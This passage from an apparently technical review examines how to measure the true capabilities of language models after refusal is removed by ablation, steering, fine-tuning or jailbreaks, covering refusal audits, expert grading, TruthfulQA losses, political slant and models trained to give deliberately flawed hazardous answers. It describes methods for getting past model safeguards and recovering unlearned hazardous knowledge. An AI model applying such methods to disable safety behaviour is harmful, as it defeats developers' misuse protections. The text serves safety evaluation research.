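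On politically sensitive subjects, a model can answer every question and still give a one-sided account. Frank put 16 such questions in Chinese to several original Qwen models. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused a quarter of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, so they would look the most open by refusal rate alone. But when an AI judge rated the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Chinese Communist Party propaganda), both newer models averaged 5.00 and Qwen3-8B averaged 4.83. Such ratings are rough, but the same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events.

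Removing a model's refusals may not remove its political slant. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two models with their refusal-ablated copies on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused 23 of 27 requests about 1989, and the edited copy refused none. But the copy still used the Chinese government's official names for the events as its own. It also affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English.

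Taiwan's status is disputed, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scores answers against the constitutional position of Taiwan's government. The clearest evidence of slant doesn't depend on that choice of standard. Ko converted each Traditional Chinese statement into Simplified characters, which changes the script but not the content. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt affirmed the same statement about Taiwan with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional. Refusal ablation left the gap between scripts nearly unchanged. The script made almost no difference on control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so poor reading of Simplified Chinese doesn't explain the gap.

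The edit also made Bolt more likely to answer yes in general. In Traditional Chinese, the probability of yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51 for "Is Taiwan a country?" and from 0.42 to 0.60 for "Is Taiwan part of the PRC?" An evaluator who asked only one of these questions would have wrongly concluded that the edit changed the model's position. Any yes-or-no test of a refusal-removed model can produce the same error, on any subject. Evaluators can correct for it by including both a statement and its opposite, as Ko did, and scoring the difference.

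A slanted answer can lower a capability score in the same way as a hedged one, because the model withholds something it knows. Asking the same factual question in another language or script can reveal this. If the model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, it has the knowledge, and the wrong answer is weak evidence of what it could do.

### Reasoning mode, system prompt and format

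A model that answers directly starts to refuse or comply with its first words, but a reasoning model can move toward refusal in the thinking it writes before its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning were much more alike than answers to the same prompt in general. In one model, two opening sentences could have almost the same meaning, yet one led consistently to compliance and the other to refusal. Sampling only one answer per prompt can therefore miss a refusal that different reasoning would have produced.

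A model's reasoning can also restore a refusal that an intervention has weakened. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful prompts that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused. They counteracted the refusal signal as the model ran, without editing its weights, and varied how they treated the reasoning.

| Reasoning before the answer | Refusal signal counteracted | Compliance |
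|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning, written during the intervention | Yes | 94% |
| The same new reasoning, reused | No | 48% |

In Yang and colleagues' test of one small model, the refusal rate under the intervention was 6%, 30% or 61%, depending only on the reasoning. An audit with reasoning switched off would have overestimated refusal there on a test with free reasoning. In a model whose reasoning leads it back to refusing, the same audit could underestimate refusal. The percentages may not apply to other models, but the audit and the capability test need the same reasoning mode. Young's residual refusal rates, for example, come from models with reasoning switched off and a one-line system prompt, so they don't show how often the same copies would refuse with reasoning on.

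The system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. On a set of prompts that included many Llama had refused, Wuhrmann and colleagues found that one sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the Swiss court halved its refusals. A longer system prompt that explicitly authorised sensitive content reduced them less. They ran each version only once per prompt, so the ranking is tentative. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the hidden markers that normally frame a user's message raised compliance by 7 to 30 points in Llama-2 and Gemma models but left it about the same in Llama-3.

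The answer format also needs to match. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice audit could detect no refusals in a copy that would refuse to write out the answers.

Tests that let a model use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, give it more chances to refuse. If a copy refuses 1% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, about 40% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one refusal. An audit of single prompts would find only the 1% rate. To find these refusals, evaluators have to run complete tasks with the same tools as the capability test and record the step at which the copy stopped. A refusal near the end can make the copy fail the whole task even if every earlier step was correct.

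## Checking whether the answers are any good

A copy can pass every refusal audit and still score badly because its answers are poor. Young used a classifier to label the responses of 32 refusal-ablated models to harmful prompts. It labeled 75.1% of the non-refusals harmful. The rest may have been vague, broken or off topic. Even a "harmful" label doesn't mean an answer is correct, because the classifier checks only whether the model complied with the request.

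Evaluators can judge the quality of the copy's answers to the capability test with a spot check. Software first picks out broken and unfinished answers, which is easy enough to do for the whole test. Automatic tests then grade the answers a computer can check, and experts grade a random sample of the rest.

### Broken and unfinished answers

An edit that is too strong can make a model produce empty answers, repeat one phrase or print strings of symbols. Software can catch most of this by measuring the length of each answer, the share of repeated word sequences and the share of unprintable characters. Young's filter flagged at most 0.6% of the responses from any original or main edited model, so this kind of breakdown seems to be rare after a careful edit. Normal code and tables also contain repetition, so evaluators should first run the filter on the original model's answers to harmless questions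 to measure how often it flags normal ones.

Unfinished answers are much more common. Among non-refused responses from Young's 42 main edited models, 65.8% reached the 512-token limit, which is less than a page of English. Graders can't judge whether an answer is complete if the software cut it off. Generation software normally records why each answer ended, so truncation is easy to count. The remedy is to raise the limit until few answers reach it. Discarding the truncated answers instead would remove most of the questions that need long answers, which may well be the hardest.

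Truncation can also distort a comparison between models. On one of the two datasets that Carleo and colleagues used, their smallest original model wrote valid Python 85.3% of the time and its refusal-ablated copy 94.7%. The gap arose because the original wrote longer answers and ran out of tokens before it finished the code, not because the edit had improved the model's programming.

### Tasks with checkable results

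A computer can run a program against a set of tests or compare a calculation with the known answer. Fluent writing doesn't raise the score on these checks, but the score depends on how well the check covers the task.

Carleo and colleagues, for example, tested coding models by having them add a flaw to safe code. The flaw was SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Once each of the three copies had passed a separate check for damage, the researchers ran it three times on 70 Python samples, producing 630 outputs. Software extracted the code and confirmed it was valid Python. Three code analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) then searched it for the flaw. Two of the researchers independently inspected every output that at least one analyser had flagged. They agreed on about 90% at first and settled the rest by discussion.

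The table gives the range across the two datasets.

| Model size | Original refused | Original succeeded | Copy succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0–7% | 32–50% | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5–73% | 22–94% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 88–97% |

The copies refused at most 1.7% of the time, so the differences between them reflect ability rather than willingness. The smallest copy did no better than its original, which had rarely refused. When the smallest copy failed, it often reproduced the safe code with an added comment or changed an unrelated part of the function. A refusal audit would count both kinds of failure as compliance.

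The 7-billion-parameter model also allows a direct comparison on the sensitive task, which is unusual. On one dataset, the original refused only 5% of prompts and succeeded on 94%, while the copy succeeded on 89%. The copy's rate varied by about 6 points between runs, so the 5-point gap is not clear evidence of damage.

The choice of analyser had a large effect on the success rate. Of the 630 outputs, 473 were flagged by at least one analyser, but only 71 were flagged by all three. CodeQL flagged 74, partly because its query does not recognise several of the database libraries in the samples. With CodeQL alone, the overall success rate would have been 12% instead of 75%.

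The reviewers seem to have confirmed every flagged output, because the final numbers of successes for the three copies (87, 188 and 198 out of 210) equal the numbers flagged. Nobody inspected the 157 outputs that no analyser flagged. Carleo and colleagues consider this cautious because they think missed successes would only weaken the observed effect of model size. But 123 of the 157 came from the smallest copy, so missed successes would exaggerate the effect. If a tenth of the unflagged outputs contained the flaw, the smallest copy's success rate would rise from 41% to 47% and the largest copy's from 94% to 95%. The gap would still be wide, but some of the reviewers' time would have been better spent on a random sample of unflagged outputs.

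### Expert grading

Answers to most hazardous questions can't be checked automatically. Dombrowski and colleagues write that a direct measurement would pair realistic dangerous requests with correct answers from experts. They knew of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could be a security risk. Evaluators therefore need experts to grade a sample of answers in private.

The sample has to be random, since hand-picked answers can support almost any conclusion. Before reading the answers, the experts write a rubric that lists the critical elements of a correct answer to each question. They then mark each element as right, wrong or missing, because omissions can be a sign of hedging, while confident errors suggest ignorance or damage. Mixing in answers from other models keeps the grading blind, and a few hidden repeats show whether each grader is consistent.

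The number of answers graded limits how precise the result can be. Suppose the experts find that 80% of the sampled answers are good.

| Answers graded | 95% interval for the share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

Fifty answers are enough to show that a copy is not badly broken, but not to detect a loss of 5 or 10 points.

A larger sample does not correct a grader's mistakes. Jin and colleagues had three experts rate how actionable a set of harmful answers was, and the experts agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). An AI judge ranked the answers only roughly as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.63) and scored them an average of 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. An evaluator who relied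 on such a judge's scores would overestimate how useful a copy's answers are.

AI judges can also miss serious errors. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) used one to look for fatal flaws in the answers of refusal-ablated models, meaning errors that make the procedure fail as written for reasons a layperson wouldn't know. A weapons expert who could not see the judge's labels then graded 140 of the answers and reached a verdict on 101. The expert confirmed 42 of the 49 flaws the judge had reported, but also found fatal flaws in about 21 of the 52 answers it had passed.

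Those error rates can change a conclusion. If the judge flagged 20% of a copy's answers as flawed, the true figure would be about 49% based on the expert's results (86% of the flagged answers plus 40% of the rest). This is a rough estimate because it relies on one expert and a mixture of models. Some of the models had been trained to give wrong answers, and the judge missed only 6 of the 39 flawed answers the expert found from those models, compared with 17 of 22 from ordinary refusal-ablated models. As with refusal labels, experts therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the same copy, including many of the answers it passed.

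Judges may also refuse to grade. When Russinovich tried two judges from another company, they labelled only 64% and 42% of the answers and refused the rest. Most of the missing labels were for the most hazardous content, so the labelled answers were not a fair sample.

### Publishing results without publishing the answers

Without printing any answers, evaluators can report how many they sampled, how many they excluded at each stage and why, the share given each grade, the interval around that share and how well the graders agreed. Russinovich plans to release numerical verdicts for each answer, along with hashes (digital fingerprints) of the files, so that readers can recompute the rates. The text of the answers stays under restricted access. Carleo and colleagues publish their scoring software and overall measurements but not the edited models or the flawed code.

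The drawback is that readers can check the arithmetic but not the grades, so they may not be able to tell if a rubric was too lenient. A second organisation with secure access to the answers could regrade a random sample and publish only how often it agreed with the original grades.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

The hardest case for these checks is a model that its developer has trained to mislead anyone who removes its refusals. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained eight open-weight models this way to defend against misuse. As released, the models still refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones much as before. Once someone ablates refusal, the models answer hazardous requests fluently, but many answers get a critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of steps.

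Seven of the eight models met the criteria Russinovich had set. The judge found fatal flaws in 51–90% of these models' answers to held-out hazardous requests after refusal ablation, compared with 2–45% for their versions without the defensive training. Correcting for the expert's verdicts roughly halves the difference, but the defence still had an effect in every successful model the audit covered.

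Several of the usual checks would miss the problem:

| Check | Result for the defended models |
|---|---|
| Refusal audit | Each copy passed, with at most 20% refusals |
| Filter for broken text | Each copy passed, with at most 25% broken responses |
| Multiple-choice tests (MMLU and WMDP) | No change beyond noise from the defensive training |
| Harmless questions about laboratory protocols | 2.9 points fewer correct answers on average after ablation |
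| AI rating of apparent quality, from 0 to 1 | Within 0.18 of the undefended copy in 14 of 16 comparisons |
| Rubric that rewards the presence of content | No credit lost by any of 24 falsified answers |

The defensive training leaves the model's knowledge in place but changes what it writes after ablation. Multiple-choice tests don't detect this change because the model only has to recognise the right answer. If an ablated copy does well on multiple choice but badly on written answers, an evaluator should suspect this kind of training, although hedging, damage or lack of skill can produce the same pattern.

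Ratings of apparent quality can even be higher for false answers. On one set of harmful requests, the defended copy of Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the undefended copy. But 57% of the defended copy's well-rated answers had fatal flaws, compared with 18% of the undefended copy's.

For the last row of the table, Russinovich took 24 top-scoring answers from undefended copies, falsified them and scored them again with rubrics from FORTRESS, a set of hazardous test prompts. Those rubrics check whether an answer contains certain content, not whether the content is correct. To test correctness, a rubric has to state the correct value of each critical element, and someone has to check the answer against it.

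Expert grading of this kind would show that the answers are bad but not why. The undefended copy of gpt-oss-20b already had fatal flaws in 45% of its answers, so a high error rate alone isn't evidence of deliberate falsification. Comparing a copy that has had refusal removed with the released model doesn't help either, because the released model declines the hazardous questions. Evaluators could expose the defence if they had the model as it was before the defensive training. They could ablate refusal in both versions and compare how often the answers are flawed. The defence depends on only the developer having the earlier version, so an outside evaluator has to ask the developer whether the released model has had such training.

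An evaluator who did not know about the training would conclude that the original model lacks abilities it still has. This risk is mostly a future one, because Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

### Answer quality in ordinary refusal-removed models

The evidence on models without such a defence is more encouraging, though thin. Dombrowski and colleagues found no material drop in the quality of refusal-ablated Llama models' answers, but they used 100 harmless trivia questions and one AI judge. A sample of that size can easily miss a loss of a few points. Trivia questions also have short answers, so they don't test whether a model can still write a long procedure without mistakes. Among the copies made by further training, ratings dropped less in larger models. Young says the large benchmark losses in a few ablated models qualify the finding that ablation preserves quality.

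In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) found that suppressing refusal made models comply with misuse requests much more often but improved their task scores only slightly. They tested three small Qwen models on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and on 10 requests for misuse. They suppressed the refusal direction while the models ran, without editing the weights. Unsafe compliance, the share of misuse requests that the models went along with, rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, and suppressing a random direction instead raised it to 0.47.

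The small gain is close to what the drop in refusals predicts, so it is not evidence that the models' answers got worse. The originals refused only 17% of the security tasks, and the altered models still refused 11%. If a refusal scores zero, the originals averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they answered. The same accuracy with 11% refusals would give a score of 0.49, and the observed score was 0.50. The rise in unsafe compliance was measured on different prompts, where any non-refusal with procedural language counted as unsafe. Nobody graded those answers for accuracy, so their quality is unknown.

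The scores also depend heavily on which tasks the test includes. In a pilot with 26 prompts, suppressing refusal lowered the largest model's security score from 0.61 to 0.53, but on the full set it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.54. A separate test that ran the repaired code had only four tasks, so its pass rates of 0.25 and 0.50 differ by one task.

Isaac and Gervais set rules for what an evaluator may claim from such results. If refusals fall and task scores stay the same, the evaluator may claim only that refusal was reduced. If a random intervention does as well as the targeted one, the estimate of the refusal direction remains unvalidated.

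Further training produced the opposite problem. Isaac and Gervais trained the same models to stop refusing, using 240 examples of security tasks, and the average score rose to 0.87. Removing every refusal could have raised it to only about 0.55, so the training must also have taught the models either skill at the tasks or the form of answer that the scoring rewards. The answers were good, but the score would greatly overstate what the original models could do.

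## Whether checks on harmless prompts carry over to hazardous tasks

Experts can grade a copy's hazardous answers, but they can't compare them with the original's, because the original declines to give any. To conclude that the original would have done equally well, evaluators rely on an argument:

1. The copy matches the original on harmless tasks.
2. Hazardous tasks draw on the same abilities as harmless ones.
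3. Therefore, the copy also matches the original on hazardous tasks.

Parity checks test whether a model with refusal removed keeps its abilities on harmless prompts. Hazardous tasks plausibly draw on the same abilities, since planning a dangerous experiment takes much the same chemistry and arithmetic as planning a safe one. But the results carry over only if the edit affects those abilities equally on both kinds of prompt, and refusal removal is meant to change the model's behavior only on hazardous prompts. The edited model could do chemistry as well as before on harmless prompts but worse on hazardous ones.

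### How much the edit changes each kind of prompt

Refusal ablation removes the part of the model's internal signal that lies along the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the signal lines up with that direction, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, and it also gives the share of the signal's length that ablation removes. Epifantsev and colleagues measured this similarity in the unedited Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer where the refusal direction was strongest.

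| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Share of length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 0.03 | 3% |
| WMDP questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 | about 4% |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 | 11–12% |
| Clearly harmful prompts | 0.34 | 34% |

The WMDP rows cover questions that the model refused in most of its open-ended attempts. Ablation would remove about three times as much of the refusal signal from the open-ended versions as from the multiple-choice ones, and about ten times as much from clearly harmful prompts as from benign ones. Divergence on harmless prompts is therefore low partly because ablation has little to remove there.

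Multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject have the same weakness. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the probability of the correct letter on WMDP stayed essentially the same. This is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but weak evidence about written answers, because the edit has little effect on how the model processes these prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, the other model they tested. The size of a change also doesn't show whether the change removes anything useful.

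In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) caution that the direction removed to stop refusals might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They found that harmful prompts also activate it in base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. If the direction represents danger, removing it could weaken answers that depend on recognising danger, such as which of two laboratory mistakes is more serious.

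Other evidence suggests that the checks do carry over. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested whether ablation damages models' representations of morality, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal signals. In three model families, the probes were 100% accurate both before and after the edit. However, probes with perfect initial accuracy may miss partial damage, and the edit only cut the Llama model's refusals from 90% to 47.5%. Young also cites a study in which the weights critical to safety made up about 3% of a model's parameters and could be separated from the weights that make it generally useful. Neither study tested whether an edited copy can still write a correct answer to a hazardous question.

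### A careful edit that still lowered TruthfulQA scores

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, including conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The questions are harmless, but they are close to subjects that chat models treat with caution. Arditi and colleagues ablated refusal in 13 models, and TruthfulQA scores fell in all of them, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 on MMLU. First-token KL, which they kept below 0.1, predicted the TruthfulQA loss poorly, with a rank correlation of only about 0.2 (calculated from their tables).

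In 2026, a practitioner tested whether a more careful edit of Qwen3.5-27B would avoid this loss. Following Arditi and colleagues, the practitioner screened many candidate refusal directions and rejected any that noticeably changed predictions on harmless prompts. The selected edit had a KL of 0.034. The practitioner compared the resulting copy with a widely downloaded one whose publisher had chosen the direction by rule of thumb. The table gives two TruthfulQA scores: how often the model ranks the one true answer first, and how much probability it gives to true answers when there are several.

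| Model | True answer ranked first | Probability on true answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.27% | 58.36% | 35 of 39 |
| Cruder edit | 34.52% (−5.75) | 51.34% (−7.02) | 7 of 39 |
| Careful edit | 35.25% (−5.02) | 52.20% (−6.16) | 0 of 39 |

The practitioner had expected about three-quarters of the loss to come from the crude method, but on the second score only about an eighth did. On the first score, the two copies differ by six questions. The careful copy's net loss of 41 questions is too large to be due to chance unless its results differed from the original's on more than half the test.

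The practitioner's explanation is that screening protects behaviour on harmless prompts, whereas TruthfulQA depends partly on the caution that the edit removes. This fits the results from the 13 earlier models, but nobody has tested the mechanism directly. The experiment covers only one model and one benchmark. It also doesn't explain the size of the loss, since Arditi and colleagues' edit of Qwen 72B had the same KL, 0.034, but lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Both edits of Qwen3.5-27B removed a single direction found by similar methods, so a different kind of edit might reduce the score less.

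A lower TruthfulQA score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model corrected the premise, while the copy with refusal removed said there was no definitive proof but offered reasons for a cover-up. If a copy accepts false premises more readily, it could score lower on a hazardous test whenever the right response is to point out that a plan won't work. Evaluators can check for this with harmless questions that contain a false premise.

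### Changed judgement on a task without refusals

Removing refusal can also affect tasks far from anything a model would refuse. In Fafuła's study of share predictions, the original models never refused, yet the refusal-ablated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The increase appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

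An instruction-following check would have missed most of this. All four models gave every answer in the required format, and the Qwen copy matched its original on every compliance measure Fafuła reports. The evidence comes from one publisher's edits and one task in Polish, over 18 weeks, so the direction of the shift may not hold elsewhere.

Such a shift matters for a capability score if the score depends on which answer a model favors when it guesses. Suppose a model can only guess at some yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. If it guesses "yes" half the time, it gets 50% right. If an edit makes it guess "yes" 60% of the time, it gets 54% right with no gain in knowledge.

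Similarly, in Fafuła's data, the edited Gemma's predictions on shares in large companies earned an average of 0.57% a week when the market rose, compared with −0.04% for the original. When the market fell, the edited model's predictions lost an average of 0.61% a week, while the original's gained 0.05%. An evaluator who saw only the weeks when the market rose would have concluded that removing refusal improved the model's forecasting.

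Shifts in confidence matter most on tests that penalise wrong answers more than blanks, and on long tasks where the model decides whether to check its work. They should matter much less on multiple-choice tests with evenly distributed answers, or on coding tasks where a computer can run the model's program. Evaluators can balance the number of questions whose correct answer is "yes" or "no". They can also use harmless versions of the task to compare how often the copy with refusal removed and the original guess, stop early or check a result.

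### Harmless questions close to the hazardous ones

The simplest way to narrow the gap is to run the parity check on harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous test. For a biology test, these could be questions about ordinary laboratory methods. For a cybersecurity test, they could be defensive tasks such as repairing vulnerable code. The questions should match the test closely, including in length, answer format and number of steps, just as harmless control prompts should match the harmful ones in a refusal audit.

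Comparing the modified model with the original on questions about a subject that the original will answer can reveal damage that a general benchmark might miss because it barely covers that subject. The original answers these questions because they trigger little refusal, so the comparison can't fully show whether the results carry over to hazardous tasks. It would also miss a model trained to falsify only its hazardous answers, like the models in *Fool's Gold*.

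Evaluators can test closer to hazardous tasks by using questions that the original model refuses only some of the time. In the open-ended WMDP runs by Epifantsev and colleagues, a phrase search labelled only about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 1.3% of Qwen3-8B's as refusals. Graders could therefore compare written answers from these models and their copies with refusal removed on most of the benchmark, including many questions that the original model sometimes refuses.

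The most informative result would be how the score gap changes as the original model refuses more often. Suppose the copy scores 1 point below the original on questions the original never refuses, 3 points below on those it occasionally refuses, and 6 points below on those it usually refuses. The copy's loss would probably be larger still on questions the original always refuses, and a parity check on harmless questions would have shown only the 1-point gap. If the gap stays at 1 point throughout, it is much more plausible that the check carries over to hazardous tasks. Graders need to mark hedged answers separately, because the original may withhold information even when it answers.

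### Models whose true ability is known

Another design creates a refusal on purpose. Evaluators record a model's score on a subject it answers freely, such as mathematics. They then make the model refuse that subject, remove the refusal and test it again. The first score serves as the measure of the model's true ability, and the answers are easy to check because the subject is harmless.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used this design to study ways of getting past a model's refusals, most of them prompt attacks that leave the weights unchanged. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology, either through a standing instruction or through further training. Their measure of lost ability ignores any remaining refusals:

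jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when answering) / baseline accuracy

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the method. The worst prompt attack cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%, which would reduce a score of 94% to about 8%, but another prompt attack largely preserved accuracy, as did further training to undo the refusals. Since some methods recovered nearly all of the baseline accuracy, the artificial refusals had hidden the ability without destroying it.

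How often a method got past the refusals was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy, so a low refusal rate is not evidence of good answers here either. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy, and the loss was not greater on harder mathematics problems.

None of the eight methods was refusal ablation, so the 92% is not an estimate of what an edit would cost. What carries over is the design. Evaluators could apply the same edit to two versions of a model, one that answers mathematics and one trained to refuse it. The results might look like this:

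| Version | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mathematics | 90% | 88% |
| Trained to refuse mathematics | 90% (true ability) | 82% |

A parity check on harmless prompts would find the 2-point loss in the first row. The second row shows an 8-point loss on a subject the model had been refusing, so the check would have missed 6 of those points. Equal losses in both rows would be direct evidence that the check carries over to hazardous tasks.

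The comparison assumes that the refusal training did not weaken the model's mathematical ability. Nikolić and colleagues checked for wider damage by testing the altered models on subjects they still answered. A small Llama model trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% before the training. To check mathematical ability itself, evaluators need at least one method of removing refusal that restores most of the baseline score.

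Artificial refusals may also differ from real ones. Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse using roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples on a single subject, whereas developers train refusal across many subjects. This may make the refusal direction harder to isolate. If every refused prompt is about mathematics and every accepted one is not, the difference between them includes mathematics as well as refusal, and removing it could do damage that removing real refusals would not.

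The same difficulty affects real edits, because prompts about weapons differ from prompts about cooking in subject as well as in harm. According to Young, Petrov found no working refusal direction when the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic. This may be because the usual direction depends partly on subject matter.

To test a developer's own refusal training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded arithmetic problems to count bombs or other dangerous items. The correct answers stayed the same, but Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the problems. Because odd wording alone could make problems harder, a control set counted unicorns or other fanciful things. The worst jailbreak method cut accuracy by 26% compared with that set. The same two sets could be used to test models with refusal removed. If a model did worse with bombs than with unicorns, the hazardous wording would be the likely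 cause. But the arithmetic requires no hazardous knowledge, so a good result would not show that such knowledge survived the removal of refusal.

### Agreement between copies made by different routes

Evaluators can also compare how copies made in different ways score on the hazardous test itself. They might use one copy made by refusal ablation, another made by further training, and a helpful-only model from the developer. If each method damages a model differently, similar scores suggest that none did much damage.

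Comparing scores from models that had refusal removed in different ways works only if the methods differ enough. Two single-direction edits could both remove the same useful signal and agree on a score that is too low, as the two edits of Qwen3.5-27B nearly did on TruthfulQA. A helpful-only model is a better comparison because its developer can train it not to refuse, which leaves no refusal to remove later. It may still differ from the released model in other ways, and outside evaluators rarely have access to one. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to such models to measure lost ability on genuinely harmful tasks.

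Copies can also score differently only because some refuse more than others. When Young repeated ten edits of small models with a different random seed, the share of harmful prompts refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. For Qwen3.8-27B, Young's best copy refused 14.0% of the prompts and a copy published by someone else refused 1.4%. If both refused test questions at those rates and got 80% of the rest right, they would score 68.8% and 78.9%. Evaluators should therefore compare both the raw scores and the accuracy on questions that all the copies answered.

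*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common framework for measuring refusal and general ability after each of several kinds of changes to a model. Its capability tests include MMLU-Pro, which is harmless, so evaluators would have to add a hazardous test to learn whether the results carry over to hazardous tasks.

### Why the best copy gives the better lower bound

When sound copies disagree, the highest score is usually the most informative. A copy's score can be broken down as follows:

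copy's score = original's ability − losses + gains + chance

Remaining refusals, hedges and damage can all lower the score of a copy with refusal removed. If making the copies added no ability, then apart from chance, no copy can score above the original model's true level. Each score is then a lower bound on that level, and the highest score is the closest to it. Averaging the scores would lower the estimate, especially if one copy was badly damaged.

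Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* how much a wider search can raise the bound. They applied eight methods meant to make a model forget hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 24–32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then tried to recover the knowledge, either through prompts alone or by altering the models' weights or internal signals.

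Prompts alone recovered at most 39% for the best model from each forgetting method, so an evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best alteration brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it had trouble writing fluently, so some of its ability may really have been lost. The better of two kinds of further training matched or beat the best prompt method on 64 of the study's 65 models, and matched or beat a private prompt method from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

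These models had hidden knowledge as well as refusals, and all came from one small original model. Still, their true ability was roughly known, and even the best result from several methods often fell short of it. A low best score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. This is a problem for safety arguments based on inability, like the one Shah and colleagues describe, because they require an upper limit on ability and the best copy's score provides only a lower limit.

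The best score can also overstate the original model's ability, because further training can teach the copy something new, as it did when Isaac and Gervais trained models on security tasks. To detect this, evaluators can apply the same training to a model that already answers freely and see whether its score rises. In a similar control by Che and colleagues, altering the original Llama model raised its biology score only from 70% to 71%, so the alterations seem to have added little knowledge.

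The best prompt method raised the same model's score to 75%. The weights had not changed, so this was not added ability in the same sense. Whether 75% counts as the original model's capability depends on how much help the evaluator means to allow.

Picking the highest of several scores also favours the luckiest copy. If five equally able copies take a 200-question test, and any two of them differ on whether they get the answer right on 10% of the questions, the best score will be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. With ten copies, it will be about 2.4 points too high. Evaluators can avoid this by using half the questions to choose the best copy and reporting its score on the other half.

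They should also use only a single copy's score. If a question counted as solved whenever any copy got it right, five copies guessing independently on four-option questions would score about 76%.

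## Which thresholds justify trusting the score

After running the checks, an evaluator still has to decide whether the copy is good enough. Published work usually uses a fixed cut-off, such as a KL divergence below 0.1 or a refusal rate of at most 5%. Researchers chose these numbers for other purposes, and none of them shows how far a copy's score on hazardous tasks could be from the original's true ability. Evaluators can set a more useful threshold by starting from the decision the score has to support.

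### Where the 0.1 limit on KL divergence comes from

The KL limit of 0.1 goes back at least to 2024, when Arditi and colleagues used it to choose which refusal direction to remove. For each model, they started with many candidate directions and discarded those whose removal gave an average first-token KL of 0.1 or more on 32 harmless prompts. They then applied two other filters and kept the remaining candidate that reduced refusal most. The limit was meant to exclude directions whose removal noticeably changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. In describing the procedure, they don't explain why they chose 0.1 rather than, say, 0.05 or 0.2.

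The 0.1 KL limit is a filter for removing bad candidates, and passing it does not guarantee that a copy has kept its capabilities. In the study that introduced the limit, the edited Qwen 7B passed with a KL of 0.069 but lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, both statistically significant.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reuses the whole earlier selection procedure, including the cap. Young used the same cap without citing a source for it in the main text. In Young's main study, the cap was both too strict and too loose. In 23 of 32 searches, it ruled out at least one version of the edit that left fewer refusals than the version Young selected. It also admitted the edit that lowered Gemma-4-31B's mean capability by 21.4 points.

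The same KL limit can also mean different things depending on the direction of measurement. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) measures first-token KL from the edited model to the original, the reverse of the usual direction. In the earlier example, the edit lowered a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001. That edit would fail a limit of 0.1 nats in the usual direction, where the KL is 0.37, but would narrowly pass in reverse.

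Refusal cut-offs vary just as much. Petrov called an edit successful if the model refused none of 10 harmful prompts, a result consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 26%. That was enough for Petrov, who wanted to know whether a refusal direction worked at all, but would not be enough for a capability test.

### An acceptance rule with three conditions

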